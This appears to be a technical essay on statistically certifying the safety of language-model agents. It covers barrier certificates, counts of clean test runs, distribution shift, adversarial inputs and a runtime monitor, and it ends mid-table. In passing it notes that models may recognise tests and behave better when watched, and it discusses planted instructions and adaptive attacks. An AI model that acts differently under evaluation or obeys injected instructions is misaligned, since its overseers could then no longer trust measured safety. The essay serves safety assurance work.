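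A developer can use both methods for the same agent. The shield can block deletions and large transfers that lack the required confirmation, and the developer can estimate the remaining risk from runs with the shield in place. If the developer replaces the model, that estimate is no longer valid, but the certificate for the blocked calls still holds as long as the tools, the permissions and the environment's responses stay the same.

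## What the stated confidence covers, and when counting failures is enough

A developer can assess the risk that remains with a shield in place by fitting a barrier to sampled transitions, or by running the agent many times and counting how often it causes harm. Counting needs fewer assumptions and usually much less data, but it supports a narrower claim.

### Parts of a claim that carry no number

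Suppose a certificate states that, with 99% confidence, an agent deletes production data in at most 1.5% of runs of up to 50 tool calls. The 1.5% is an upper limit on the chance of a deletion in a future run, and the 99% allows for the chance that the data are unrepresentative. The certificate doesn't specify whether the 1.5% applies to every task or only to the average over tasks. If one task in a hundred always ends in a deletion and the others never do, the average risk is 1%, which is within the limit, even though the risk for that one task is 100%.

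Both numbers also depend on assumptions that have no probability attached. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says a safety evaluation needs enough trials, test inputs that represent real use, and good results that generalise beyond those inputs. Only the number of trials comes from a formula. A barrier may also rely on the Markov assumption, a Lipschitz constant or a list of possible outcomes, and the confidence level covers none of these.

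A very high confidence level takes relatively few extra runs to reach, so it shouldn't reassure anyone much. Bounding the risk at 1% takes 459 independent runs without harm at 99% confidence, and only 1,375 at 99.9999%. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the model recognised the tests and behaved better because of it, the extra 916 runs don't reduce that doubt.

### From one step to a whole run

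Barrier methods usually sample single steps, while users care about whole runs. A scenario program bounds ε, the fraction of states at which the barrier conditions fail, under the distribution the tester sampled from. Salamati and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant to rule out the remaining failures. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) includes a method that omits this step, so the number of samples doesn't depend on the dimension of the state, but a small set of failing states may remain.

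An agent may visit bad states far more often than the tester sampled them. Ten true-or-false facts have 1,024 combinations, so one bad state makes up about 0.1% of a uniform sample. If that state is "holds production credentials during a migration", an agent that deploys software might pass through it in every run.

Suppose that, at every step, the agent is at most κ times as likely to be in any given state as the tester was to sample it. It then has at most a κε chance of being in a failing state at each step. Adding these chances over T steps gives

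P(harm within T steps) ≤ (1 + cT)/λ + κTε.

With κ = 1, ε = 0.1% and T = 50, the last term is 5%. If the agent is certain to be in one particular state at some step, κ is 1,024 and the bound exceeds 100%. Nobody knows κ for a black-box agent in advance, and estimating it requires the rollouts that single-step sampling was supposed to replace.

### A one-step guarantee for black boxes

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, accept this limitation and certify only the next step (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Their method requires no equations or Lipschitz constant, but the tester must be able to start the system in randomly chosen states.

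In the simplest version, the tester draws N states, observes one next state for each, and looks for a barrier that none of these pairs violates. If the barrier is linear in its m coefficients and

N ≥ (2/α) · (ln(1/β) + m + 1),

then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction α of new pairs violate it. Suppose more than 5% of states each had more than a 5% chance of a violation. More than 0.25% of all pairs would then be violations, so α = 0.25% rules this out. For four coefficients and β = 0.000001, this takes 15,053 pairs.

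The result guarantees, with 99.9999% confidence, that at least 95% of the safe states have at least a 95% chance of leading to another safe state. It guarantees nothing about the remaining states, which make up at most 5%. Even an agent that never visited those states could have a 92% chance of becoming unsafe within 50 steps, because 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.08.

In return, the method needs far less data. In the paper's examples with the simplest barriers, each additional state variable doubles the number of coefficients, so ten variables would require 1,024 coefficients and about 830,000 pairs. The Lipschitz method needed 7 × 10²⁰ sampled states in the earlier ten-variable example. But the search fails if any sampled step leaves the safe set, and an agent that occasionally deletes data will eventually produce such a step. For such systems, Wu and colleagues offer a version based on the barrier's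 average over several next states.

Wu and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee again at each step while the system runs. They argue that the fraction of safe states is a property of the safe set and doesn't depend on where the system goes. This is true, but it also means that a user can't estimate from the fraction how likely a particular run is to reach the uncovered 5%. They acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee safety for every trajectory.

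### Finite-time and infinite-time guarantees

Two results from 2026 do cover whole runs, but both require known equations of motion. Only the distribution of the random disturbances may be unknown. In their finite-time paper, Wu and colleagues write the next state as f(x, d), where f is known and d is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. For each sampled disturbance, a solver can then enforce the barrier condition at every state at once. With

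M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + m)

sampled disturbances, a new disturbance violates the condition somewhere with probability at most ε. The disturbances at different steps are independent, so a run that starts in the certified set stays there for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. This holds for all starting states in the set together, with confidence 1 − β.

For example, a 1% risk bound over 50 steps requires ε to be about 0.0002. With ten coefficients and 99% confidence, this takes about 145,000 sampled disturbances. A harmful disturbance that occurs in 0.5% of steps will almost certainly be among them, and the barrier condition must hold for every sample. The solver then has to exclude every state from which that disturbance does harm, which may leave none.

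The same paper's version for expected values doesn't extend to whole runs, because its confidence applies to one fixed state at a time. If the bound for each state has 99% confidence, the confidence that the bounds for 50 chosen states all hold could be as low as 50%. A run also passes through states that nobody chose in advance.

The infinite-time paper by Wu and colleagues also requires the certifier to know which disturbances are possible. They prove that a system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which no possible disturbance can make the system leave. The certifier first computes such a set from the equations, then uses sampled disturbances to bound the probability of reaching it safely within K steps from below by (1 − ε)ᴷ. Once the system is in this set, it stays safe forever.

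Neither theorem applies to a language-model agent, because nobody can write down f, but the idea of an invariant set is still useful. If an agent takes no further action once it has finished, the finished state is an invariant set. A tester who lets every run finish therefore observes all the harm the agent could cause in that run, and needs no separate argument about the horizon. If the tester cuts runs off at 50 steps, they don't observe any harm the agent would have caused after that.

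### Counting clean runs

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without causing harm. If its true risk is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below β for every p greater than

ρ = 1 − β^(1/n).

So if a tester plans n runs and claims a risk of at most ρ only when every run is clean, the tester makes a false claim with probability at most β. At 95% confidence, ρ is roughly 3/n. The table gives the number of clean runs needed.

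| Risk bound | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

At one cent per step and 50 steps per run, 299 runs cost about $150 and three million cost $1.5 million. The calculation requires independent runs from the distribution the agent will meet in use, and a reliable way to recognise harm. It doesn't require an abstract state, so it doesn't need the Markov assumption.

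Small tests reveal little about rare harm. Kaur considers a test with 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. A test this size can support a 1% bound, but a model with a harm rate of 0.1% is still 77% as likely to pass without a failure as one with a rate of 0.05%, so passing barely helps to tell them apart.

Requiring zero failures can also reject a safe agent. The made-up agent with production credentials has a risk of 0.47% over 50 steps, well below 1%, but it would get through 299 runs without a deletion only about a quarter of the time. A tester can instead decide in advance to accept at most one failure in 473 runs, or two in 628, and still support the 1% bound at 95% confidence. With 1,700 runs and up to ten failures allowed, the made-up agent would pass about four times in five.

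Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, apply more general inequalities to agents that write code or browse the web. These inequalities also work for harm scores between 0 and 1, but they are loose when harm is rare. For 299 clean runs, their version of Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.9%, and the empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the observed variance, gives 4.1%. The exact calculation above gives 1%.

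Published results often lack the information needed for any of these calculations. "0% harmful" could mean no failures in 20 runs, which supports a bound of 14% at 95% confidence, or none in 2,000, which supports 0.15%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated rollouts of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks with 30 attempts each. Neither total can directly replace n in the formula. If a report doesn't state how it rounds, even "0%" could include a few failures.

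### Testing a dangerous task in parts

If harm requires several unlikely steps in a row, testers can test each step separately by starting the agent at that step. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study what such tests prove when the agent fails every attempt. Their example has four steps, with ten failed attempts at each. By their method, the chance that the agent passes all four in a row is then at most 0.006%, with 97.5% confidence. To support the same bound with complete rollouts, testers would need about 61,000 runs without harm.

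Forty short tests can replace 61,000 rollouts because the method multiplies the four probabilities. Multiplying them is valid only if the limit for each milestone holds after every possible history. Suppose 1% of runs involve a user who can talk the agent into anything, and the agent passes every milestone in those runs and none in the others. Each milestone then has a 1% success rate. Multiplying two of these rates gives 0.01%, but the agent passes both milestones in 1% of runs.

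An agent may also get many attempts after deployment. For a total risk of 1%, the same forty tests cover 169 attempts at single milestones if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that their tests can't show whether the limits measured from prepared states still hold in deployment.

### What a barrier adds

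In the three-room example, 21 rollouts without a failure (63 transitions) would support the same risk bound as the 2.4 billion transitions that Salamati and colleagues used, but only on average over random starts. That average bound could hold even if up to a fifth of the permitted starts always led to harm, whereas the barrier's bound covers every start. The difference matters if an attacker or an unlucky user can choose the start. If there are only a few kinds of start, testers can still count failures for each. For 100 types of task, bounding the risk at 1% for every type at once, with 99% confidence overall, takes 917 failure-free runs per type, or 91,700 in total.

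For long horizons, a barrier reduces the total number of test steps only if the tester can rule out direct harm from most states by some other means, such as reading the code. To show with 95% confidence that the risk over 10,000 steps is at most 1%, a tester needs 299 clean runs, or about 3 million steps. A barrier built from single steps must keep the average risk per step to about one in a million, and showing this for just one state from which harm could follow directly also takes about 3 million clean steps. The tester can run these single steps in parallel, which helps if a real run lasts months.

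A barrier also has a value at every state, which can serve as a warning during a run. A failure count gives the same risk estimate for every run and doesn't show which states are dangerous. But a function can be a useful alarm without being a valid certificate, and testers can measure how well it works by counting missed harms and false alarms.

Counting failures is usually the better choice when an agent handles a known mix of tasks in a few hundred tool calls or fewer and the risk bound needed is no lower than about 0.1%. A barrier is worth its extra assumptions when the guarantee must cover every starting state, or when engineers can derive most of the possible transitions from code and permissions. Even then, running some full rollouts is an easy way to check those assumptions. If a barrier gives a risk bound of 1.5% but 40 of 1,000 independent rollouts end in harm, at least one of its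 assumptions is almost certainly false.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

The confidence level assumes that the tester fixed the claim before seeing the data. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter on 299 runs each and reports one that had no failures. If every version has a true risk just above 1%, each has almost a 5% chance of having no failures. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 64%.

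The simplest correction is to choose a version with one data set and test it on another. The developer can also divide the permitted error among the 20 versions. Each version then needs 99.75% confidence, which takes 597 runs without a failure instead of 299.

Dividing the error among the candidates doesn't work for a fitted barrier, because the solver chooses from infinitely many functions. Without fresh data, the certifier needs a theorem that covers all of them, which is why the sample size in the one-step result depends on the number of coefficients, m.

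Reuse of samples can be hard to spot inside a proof. Wu and colleagues correct an earlier theorem, which two of them had co-written, because its proof used the same sampled times in two stages. They use fresh disturbances in the second stage. In the infinite-time paper, they set part of the optimization problem with a separate data set and keep that part fixed when they draw the certification data.

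Error probabilities also add up within a single certificate, as they did for the risk bound and the classifier's miss rate. Salamati and Zamani therefore state a confidence of 1 − β − βₛ, where β is the error probability for the sampled states and βₛ is the error probability for the averages over next states.

### Retrying until a version passes

When an agent fails a test, developers normally fix it and test it again. Even with new runs each time, every attempt gives an unsafe version another chance to pass by luck. If the fixes never bring the risk below 1%, a developer who keeps repeating the 299-run test will probably complete it without a failure eventually.

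To correct for repeated attempts, the developer can make each one stricter than the one before, for example by giving attempt j an error probability of β/(j(j + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most β however many attempts there are. With β = 5%, a 1% risk bound takes 368 clean runs on the first attempt, 477 on the second and 766 on the tenth. The developer has to count every attempt, including unreported ones. Each attempt also needs new tasks, because a fix may work only for the tasks that exposed the problem.

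### Stopping early

A tester can safely stop a zero-failure test at the first harmful run, because the agent has already failed. But extending the test until the results look good again raises the chance of passing an unsafe agent. Suppose the plan was 299 clean runs, and the tester extends the test to 473 runs after one failure, 628 after two and 773 after three. Each test alone has a 5% error probability, but an agent with a risk just above 1% has about an 11% chance of passing at one of the four points. Further extensions increase this chance.

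A tester can avoid this by fixing the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, or by dividing the error probability among the planned stopping points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' definition of a valid test requires the probability of ever certifying an unsafe agent to be at most β, even if the tester decides when to stop as the results come in.

Ville's inequality, which underlies the barrier bound, also gives a simple test of this kind. To test whether the risk is below 1%, the tester starts with a score of 1. Each clean run multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, and each harmful run multiplies it by 0.2. If the true risk is 1% or more, the expected score never rises, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check the score after every run and certify the agent with 95% confidence as soon as it reaches 20. This takes 373 runs if none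 is harmful, and each harmful run adds about 200 more.

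## What must be assumed about changes between testing and use

The confidence level of a sampled certificate depends on the assumption that runs in use follow the same distribution as the test runs. Any difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift. If the shift could be of any kind or size, even a million clean test runs would give no information about the next real one. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), a paper about parked electric cars, notes that provable guarantees are extremely hard to give without some link between the two distributions. A certifier therefore has to assume a limit on the shift, and can then correct the risk bound for any shift within that limit.

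### What can change

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists several sources of shift for agents: tools whose interfaces change, attackers who adapt, stored memories that go out of date, and contexts longer than those in training. An agent's own actions can also change its environment, which changes what the agent does next. The table shows which changes invalidate a certificate for one agent's policy and which invalidate a certificate for the interface (the permitted tool calls and the environment's responses to them).

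| What changes | Policy certificate | Interface certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | Fails, unless the abstract state records everything about the task that affects the agent's choices | Holds |
| Starting state | Holds for every start that the barrier covers | Holds for every start with a computed bound |
| Environment's answers | Fails | Fails, unless the new probabilities lie within the confidence sets |
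| Model | Fails | Holds, if the environment responds to the new model's calls in the same way |
| Other agents | Fails | Fails, unless the lists of outcomes and the confidence sets allow for their actions |

A policy certificate depends on the mix of tasks because it averages over what the agent does in each abstract state. If agents with production credentials mostly read logs during testing but mostly migrate databases in use, the probabilities of the next state change even though the model is the same. If the model itself changes, Bensalem and colleagues would keep the structure of their three-layer certificate but re-estimate all its probabilities from new runs.

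A certificate that holds for one agent alone can fail when other agents are present. Suppose one agent may read secrets but not send messages, and another may send messages but not read secrets. If they share a folder, they can leak a secret together. Bensalem and colleagues also warn that messages from other agents can lead an agent to false beliefs even if no single message is openly malicious, and their three layers don't check such messages.

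### Adding a total-variation distance

The total-variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here the distributions are those of complete runs in testing and in use. Since "the run causes harm" is an event,

P(harm in use) ≤ P(harm in testing) + d ≤ ρ + d.

Suppose 2% of real runs involve a tool that no test included, and the other 98% follow the test distribution. Then d is at most 2%, and a risk bound of 1.5% becomes 3.5%.

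The same correction works for single steps. If the next-state distributions in testing and use differ by at most d₁ in total variation from every state, the bound rises by at most Td₁. This matches the Tη/2 that Baheri and Wei add for history dependence, because η is an L1 distance, which is twice the total-variation distance.

The correction allows for the possibility that every run affected by the shift ends in harm, so it is of little use for very small risks. With d = 0.1%, a bound of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand.

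### Multiplying by a likelihood ratio

Suppose instead that no run is more than Λ times as probable in use as in testing. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful runs gives

P(harm in use) ≤ Λ · P(harm in testing) ≤ Λρ.

For example, database migrations might make up 5% of the test tasks and 20% of the real ones, while the agent handles each kind of task as before. Then Λ = 4, and the bound rises from 1.5% to 6%. Adding the total-variation distance, which is 15 percentage points, would instead give 16.5%. If the original bound were one in a million, multiplying by Λ would give four in a million, while adding the distance would give about 15%.

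A per-step ratio is less useful because it compounds over a run. If every next state can be up to 1.1 times as probable as in testing, a run of 50 steps can be up to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as probable.

When only the mix of known task types changes, the certifier can avoid the correction by bounding each type separately, because a 1% bound that holds for every type also holds for any mix of them.

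### Inputs absent from the test data

If an input has some chance of appearing in use but none of appearing in testing, its likelihood ratio is infinite, so no finite Λ exists, however rare the input is. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* that earlier methods based on bounded likelihood ratios or related measures can't handle such shifts.

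A change between testing and use differs from an input that the tests could have included but happened to miss. An input with a 0.01% chance of appearing in each run has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a thousand runs, but the confidence level already allows for that.

When test environments are artificial, testing and use may have no possible runs in common. For example, if every test uses an invented company and no real run does, then Λ is infinite and d is 1. *EvalDetectBench* and similar work suggest that models can detect such differences, so the certifier can't assume that they don't matter.

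### Adding a Wasserstein distance to the drift

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other, so it reflects how far apart outcomes are. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) recommends it for images because it remains informative when the test distribution and the new one have no inputs in common.

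Suppose that in every state, the distribution of the next state in use is within a Wasserstein distance w of the one in testing. If the barrier B changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving the probability changes B's expected value by at most Lw. The drift allowance therefore grows from c to c + Lw, and

P(harm within T steps) ≤ (1 + (c + Lw)T)/λ.

With λ = 100, c = 0.01 and T = 50, the original bound is 1.5%. If Lw = 0.02, it becomes

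(1 + 0.03 × 50)/100 = 2.5%.

The increase is proportional to the horizon because the drift condition applies at each step, whatever state the run has reached. Without such a condition, small errors can compound. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) bounds the errors in a reservoir simulation, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps if each step magnifies differences between states.

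For agents, the main difficulty is L. If the made-up agent's states "holds credentials" and "has deleted data" are a distance of 1 apart, the barrier rises from 2 to 100 over that distance, so L is at least 98. If Lw = 0.02, w can then be only about 0.0002, so the probability of a deletion at each step can rise by at most 0.02 percentage points. Text embeddings can make L even larger, as in the earlier example of the staging and production databases. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions change, but they say that a suitable measure of distance between meanings doesn't exist yet.

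Control engineers have used the Wasserstein distance for physical systems. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) builds an allowance for shift into a control barrier function. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that decides when to switch from a fast policy to a certified backup policy. The filter samples possible outcomes and compares the failure rate with a threshold that allows for a Wasserstein shift. The paper tests it on vehicles, including a racing car and a fighter jet. To use such a filter, a language-model agent would need an equally safe backup policy, and halting is not always safe enough.

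### Scenario optimization under shift

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, prove a similar result for scenario programs. Their theorem covers any decision that a convex program of a certain form fits to N independent samples, and bounds the probability that it fails on a new case. The distribution of new cases may differ from that of the samples by a Wasserstein distance of up to w. For any radius R chosen in advance, with confidence 1 − β,

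P(failure in use) ≤ ε(s) + w/R.

Here s is the number of samples that have a failure within distance R or lie exactly on the boundary of the decision. The function ε increases with s.

The proof pairs each new case with a test case so that the average distance within pairs is essentially w. At most a fraction w/R of the pairs can then be more than R apart. In every other pair, if the new case fails, the test case has a failure within R of it, and ε(s) bounds the probability of that.

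One example starts with 500 random points from a disk of radius 1 and the smallest convex shape that contains them. A failure is a new point outside the shape. For w = 0.001, the best of 30 radii gave a bound of 20.9% on the failure rate, with 99.9% confidence. Two shifts designed to be harmful produced actual failure rates of 7.2% and 11.8%. With 2,000 points and w = 0.0001, the bound was 6.6% and the actual rates were 2.6% and 3.7%.

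These bounds are reasonably tight, but the method is hard to apply to an agent. The certifier must know whether a failure exists anywhere within R of each sample. A computer can check this for a convex shape, but for a black-box agent, a tester would have to run the agent on every task close to each tested one.

### Conformal methods under shift

Conformal prediction uses scores from past cases to set a threshold that a new score will stay below with a chosen probability. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases, old and new, doesn't affect their joint probability. Aolaritei and colleagues relax this assumption. They let every score move by up to r and let a further fraction d of the cases change in any way at all. If F(q) is the proportion of scores at or below q under the original distribution, the proportion in use is at least

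F(q − r) − d.

With r = 0, this is the total-variation correction again.

The result has a useful reading for barriers. Let a run's score be the highest value that the barrier reaches during it. Then

P(harm in use) ≤ P(a test run reaches at least λ − r) + d.

In other words, the certifier counts near misses as harm and adds d.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. Some values of r and d restored the intended 90% coverage, but the researchers found them by trying many combinations on the shifted photographs, and they leave automatic estimation to future work. Their guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a version that holds for the particular data set drawn, which is closer to the confidence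 statement of a barrier certificate.

Experiments with language models show how badly an uncorrected threshold can fail:

- *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applied thresholds from one data set to another, with an intended error rate of at most 10%. In all 12 tests, 96–100% of the resulting sets of possible answers were empty, so they couldn't contain the correct one.
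- *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reordered medical questions and mathematics problems so that their difficulty changed over time. Several methods with fixed calibration exceeded their risk limits in ten out of ten repetitions in some settings. In one case the limit was 5% and the measured risk was 14.6%. The paper's own method, whose guarantee is meant to hold at every point in the stream, never exceeded its limit in any of the 16 settings.

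Neither result shows how to adjust a certificate when the amount of shift is known. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification* recommends recalibrating on data from the new environment or using a method that adapts to drift.

### One certificate for a range of probabilities

Sometimes a certifier can only limit a transition probability to a range. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, write the unknown quantities as a parameter u and let the barrier depend on the state and u. The barrier conditions must hold for every permitted u. The proof treats u as an extra part of the state that never changes, so the ordinary theorem applies. In the "demonic" version, the conditions must also hold for every strategy, which makes it similar to an interface certificate.

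The made-up agent shows how this works. Let u be the probability that it deletes data in one step while it holds credentials, and keep its 50% chance of giving them up. Scale the barrier to 1 on the unsafe set, and give it the value 0 without credentials and u/(0.51 + u) with them. All four conditions then hold with c = 0.01u/(0.51 + u), so

P(deletion within 50 steps) ≤ 0.5u/(0.51 + u).

This gives 0.49% for u = 0.5%, 0.96% for u = 1% and 1.9% for u = 2%. If a certifier can show that u is at most 1%, the agent's risk is at most 0.96%.

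The theorem requires u to stay the same throughout a run, which rules out a server that becomes less reliable halfway through. To cover such changes, the certifier needs a single barrier that doesn't depend on u and satisfies the drift condition for every permitted value of u. Baheri and Wei meet this requirement by taking the worst case over each confidence set. For the made-up agent, the barrier for u = 1% also works for all smaller values, so the 0.96% bound holds even if u varies from step to step within that range.

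Mallik and Žikelić's program finds such barriers automatically when the transition rule is a polynomial, and they tested it on random walks. Nobody has such a rule for a language-model agent. One of their printed examples seems to be wrong, though this doesn't affect the theorem. They claim that a number has at least a 10% chance of never exceeding 90 under any strategy. But under a strategy that always adds the largest permitted amount, the number rises by at least 0.1 per step on average, so it would almost certainly pass 90.

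### Why an adversary is different

Attackers can study the agent, try many inputs and reuse the ones that work, so their inputs don't come from a fixed distribution. A tester can measure the failure rate on a collection of known attacks, but the next attack may come from outside that collection. Miah and colleagues tested a dialogue filter that stopped most attacks of one unfamiliar kind but very few of another.

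Suppose attackers reach a share q of all runs, and the certifier knows nothing about what happens in those runs. All of them could end in harm, so the best available bound is

(1 − q)ρ + q,

which is never below q. With ρ = 1.5%, attacks on 1% of runs raise the bound to about 2.5%, and attacks on 10% raise it to about 11.4%. More test runs can reduce ρ, but not q. Attackers can also increase q after the developer has published the certificate.

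An adversary is easier to handle when the size of the shift it can cause is limited. Campi and colleagues prove that their bound holds even if someone chooses the shift after seeing the fitted decision, as long as the shift stays within Wasserstein distance w. For a language model, however, a one-word change can be a small shift with a large effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which certifies filters for tool-using agents, likewise limits its claim to an attacker whose strength the certifier declares in advance, and says that the bound doesn't cover arbitrary shift.

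### Three responses to an adversary

One response is to take the worst case over inputs, requiring the drift condition to hold for every message the agent could receive, not just on average. This is feasible for a form with a hundred possible entries. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages, and a tester can't determine how a black-box model would respond to all of them.

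A shield makes the calculation much smaller because it takes the worst case over tool calls. Baheri and Wei's sandbox has only 96 state–action pairs, and their shield also stopped the planted instructions. But the certificate still depends on how the environment responds, and whoever controls a malicious website can choose its response instead of drawing it from a distribution. For such a tool, the certifier has to assume that any listed outcome could have probability 1.

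The remaining option is to make a narrower claim about a declared set of attacks. Yeon (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, makes such a claim for agents that choose tools from a public registry. A random process adds misleading tools in rounds, and each round depends on which tool the agent chose in the last. The attack therefore adapts to the agent but still has a fixed distribution that a tester can sample. For some kinds of attack, the upper bound on the probability of a correct choice fell to about 20%. This is strong evidence of a weakness, but a good result would have shown robustness only to attacks from the same process.

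*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) makes a similarly narrow claim about models that judge other models' outputs. Its test data can include jailbreaks, but changing the prompts, the model that generates the outputs or that model's sampling settings requires a new calculation with newly labelled data.

A shield is usually the best choice when harm happens through tool calls, because it limits what an attacker can achieve even with a new attack. A narrower claim is more useful for harms such as manipulation, which no list of forbidden calls can capture. A developer who makes the narrower claim should report the declared attacks alongside the bound, since the bound means little without them.

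### Where the limits could come from

The corrections are easy to prove, but d, Λ and w depend on conditions during use, so test data alone can't determine them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the total-variation distance "impractical" without knowing the probability densities, even when samples from both distributions are available.

Samples can at least show that d is large. If two distributions are a distance d apart, no judge can score above 1 − (1 − d)²/2 at telling them apart, on the scale that Li and colleagues used for distinguishing test transcripts from real ones. Their best model scored 0.89, which implies a distance of at least about 0.53. Adding 53 percentage points to any risk bound would make it useless. Much of this difference may have nothing to do with harm, so it is better to compare sequences of abstract states than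 full transcripts. The distance between the state sequences can't be larger than the distance between the transcripts, and it may be much smaller.

Developers can enforce some limits themselves. In the migration example, a scheduler that caps migrations at 20% of runs guarantees the corresponding part of Λ = 4. Keeping tool and model versions fixed removes other sources of shift. These measures work only for properties that software can recognise and control, and they don't help if users start phrasing the same kind of task differently.

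The allowance for shift can also be based on past variation. Campi and colleagues fitted a model to data from 12 flights of a remotely piloted NASA aircraft and tested it on four others. They based the allowance on how much flights typically differed. The model's error rate was 1.4% on new data from the 12 flights and 1.9% on the other four, well within the bound of 12%. A certifier could compare an agent's runs from different months or customers in the same way. But this comparison would be of little help in predicting shift in the first month after a new tool or a new kind of attack appears.

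A limited release would provide real runs and reduce the need for corrections. If enough independent real runs end without harm, they directly support a bound on the probability of harm, without an estimate of the distance between testing and use. That bound would still need an allowance for later changes.

If nobody can justify a particular limit on the shift, the certifier can calculate how much shift the certificate tolerates. If the developer accepts a risk of up to 5% and the bound is 1.5%, the shift can be as large as a total-variation distance of 3.5 percentage points, a likelihood ratio of 3.3 or an Lw of 0.07. People who know the deployment can then judge whether a larger shift is plausible.

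## Monitoring a certificate after deployment

A declared limit on distribution shift may be wrong, and a developer can discover this only while the agent is in use. The certificate limits the barrier's expected change at each step, but each real step shows only one outcome, so a single rise doesn't prove that the limit has been exceeded. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore built a monitor that accumulates evidence over many steps and raises an alarm once chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

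### A bet against the certificate

The monitor works like a gambler who bets that the certificate is wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and computes a score after every step:

score = (B(Xₜ₊₁) − B(Xₜ) − c)/ℓ.

The numerator is the amount by which the barrier's change exceeds the drift allowance. The number ℓ, fixed before the step, is an upper bound on how far the change can fall below the allowance, so the score is never less than −1. For a non-negative barrier, ℓ = B(Xₜ) + c always works.

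Before each step, the monitor also chooses a stake between 0 and 1. After the step, it multiplies its wealth by

1 + stake × score.

The monitor raises an alarm when its betting wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm. While the drift condition holds, the expected score is zero or negative, so no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most δ, however long the monitor runs. If the certificate holds for a year and then fails, the probability of an alarm before the first violation is also at most δ.

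The stakes affect only how quickly the monitor detects a violation. Giacobbe and colleagues choose the stake that would have made the wealth grow fastest on past scores, or an approximation that takes less computation and never exceeds one half. The monitor can weight all past scores equally, or give more weight to recent ones or to those from similar states. It can also divide its wealth among several strategies. It keeps part of the wealth in reserve for later bets, because a long uneventful period before a violation could otherwise use up all of it.

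### The hill-climbing robot

In the paper's running example, a robot starts at a distance of 10 from its target. At each step it either moves 0.01 closer or slips back 0.01. On flat ground it slips a quarter of the time, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate is the distance, which must keep falling at this average rate. This certificate proves that the robot will reach its target, but the monitor works the same way for a safety barrier.

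A hill between distances 7 and 3 makes slips more likely, especially at 5. With ℓ = 0.02, a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. On flat ground, the probability of a slip is 1/4, so the expected score is 1/4 × 3/4 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 0 and the bet is fair.

Suppose δ = 0.01, so that the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 100. If the hill is so steep that every step slips at the steepest point, a full stake multiplies the wealth by 1.75 at each step. The wealth is 88 after eight steps and 154 after nine, so the alarm goes off at the ninth step.

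If only half the steps slip, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.75 on half of them and shrinks by a factor of 0.75 on the others. The average growth in its logarithm is

½ ln 1.75 + ½ ln 0.75 = 0.136 per step.

The typical time to an alarm is ln 100 / 0.136, or about 34 steps, but an unlucky sequence can take much longer. Giacobbe and colleagues also prove a detection bound for a smaller, constant stake. In this case, it guarantees a 90% probability of an alarm within about 880 steps.

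A real monitor also has to learn how much to stake. In the experiments, the robot slipped at most half the time and the alarm threshold was 20. With equal weights, the median alarm came 588 steps after the robot entered the hill. The robot needs at least 200 steps to reach the steepest point.

### Detection rates in control systems

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the monitor on three sets of benchmarks, none of which included a language-model agent. They used δ = 0.05 and 50 runs per setting. The synthetic set includes the hill and violations that are persistent, delayed, temporary or recurring. The control set has a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a moving mass steered by a standard linear controller. The neural set has 16 learned controllers with learned certificates, for tasks such as collision avoidance and balancing a pendulum. The changes included weaker heating, extra water,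 sensor errors and gusts.

The table shows the average percentage of runs with an alarm in the changed settings.

| Weighting of past scores | Synthetic (18 settings) | Control (18 settings) | Neural (48 settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
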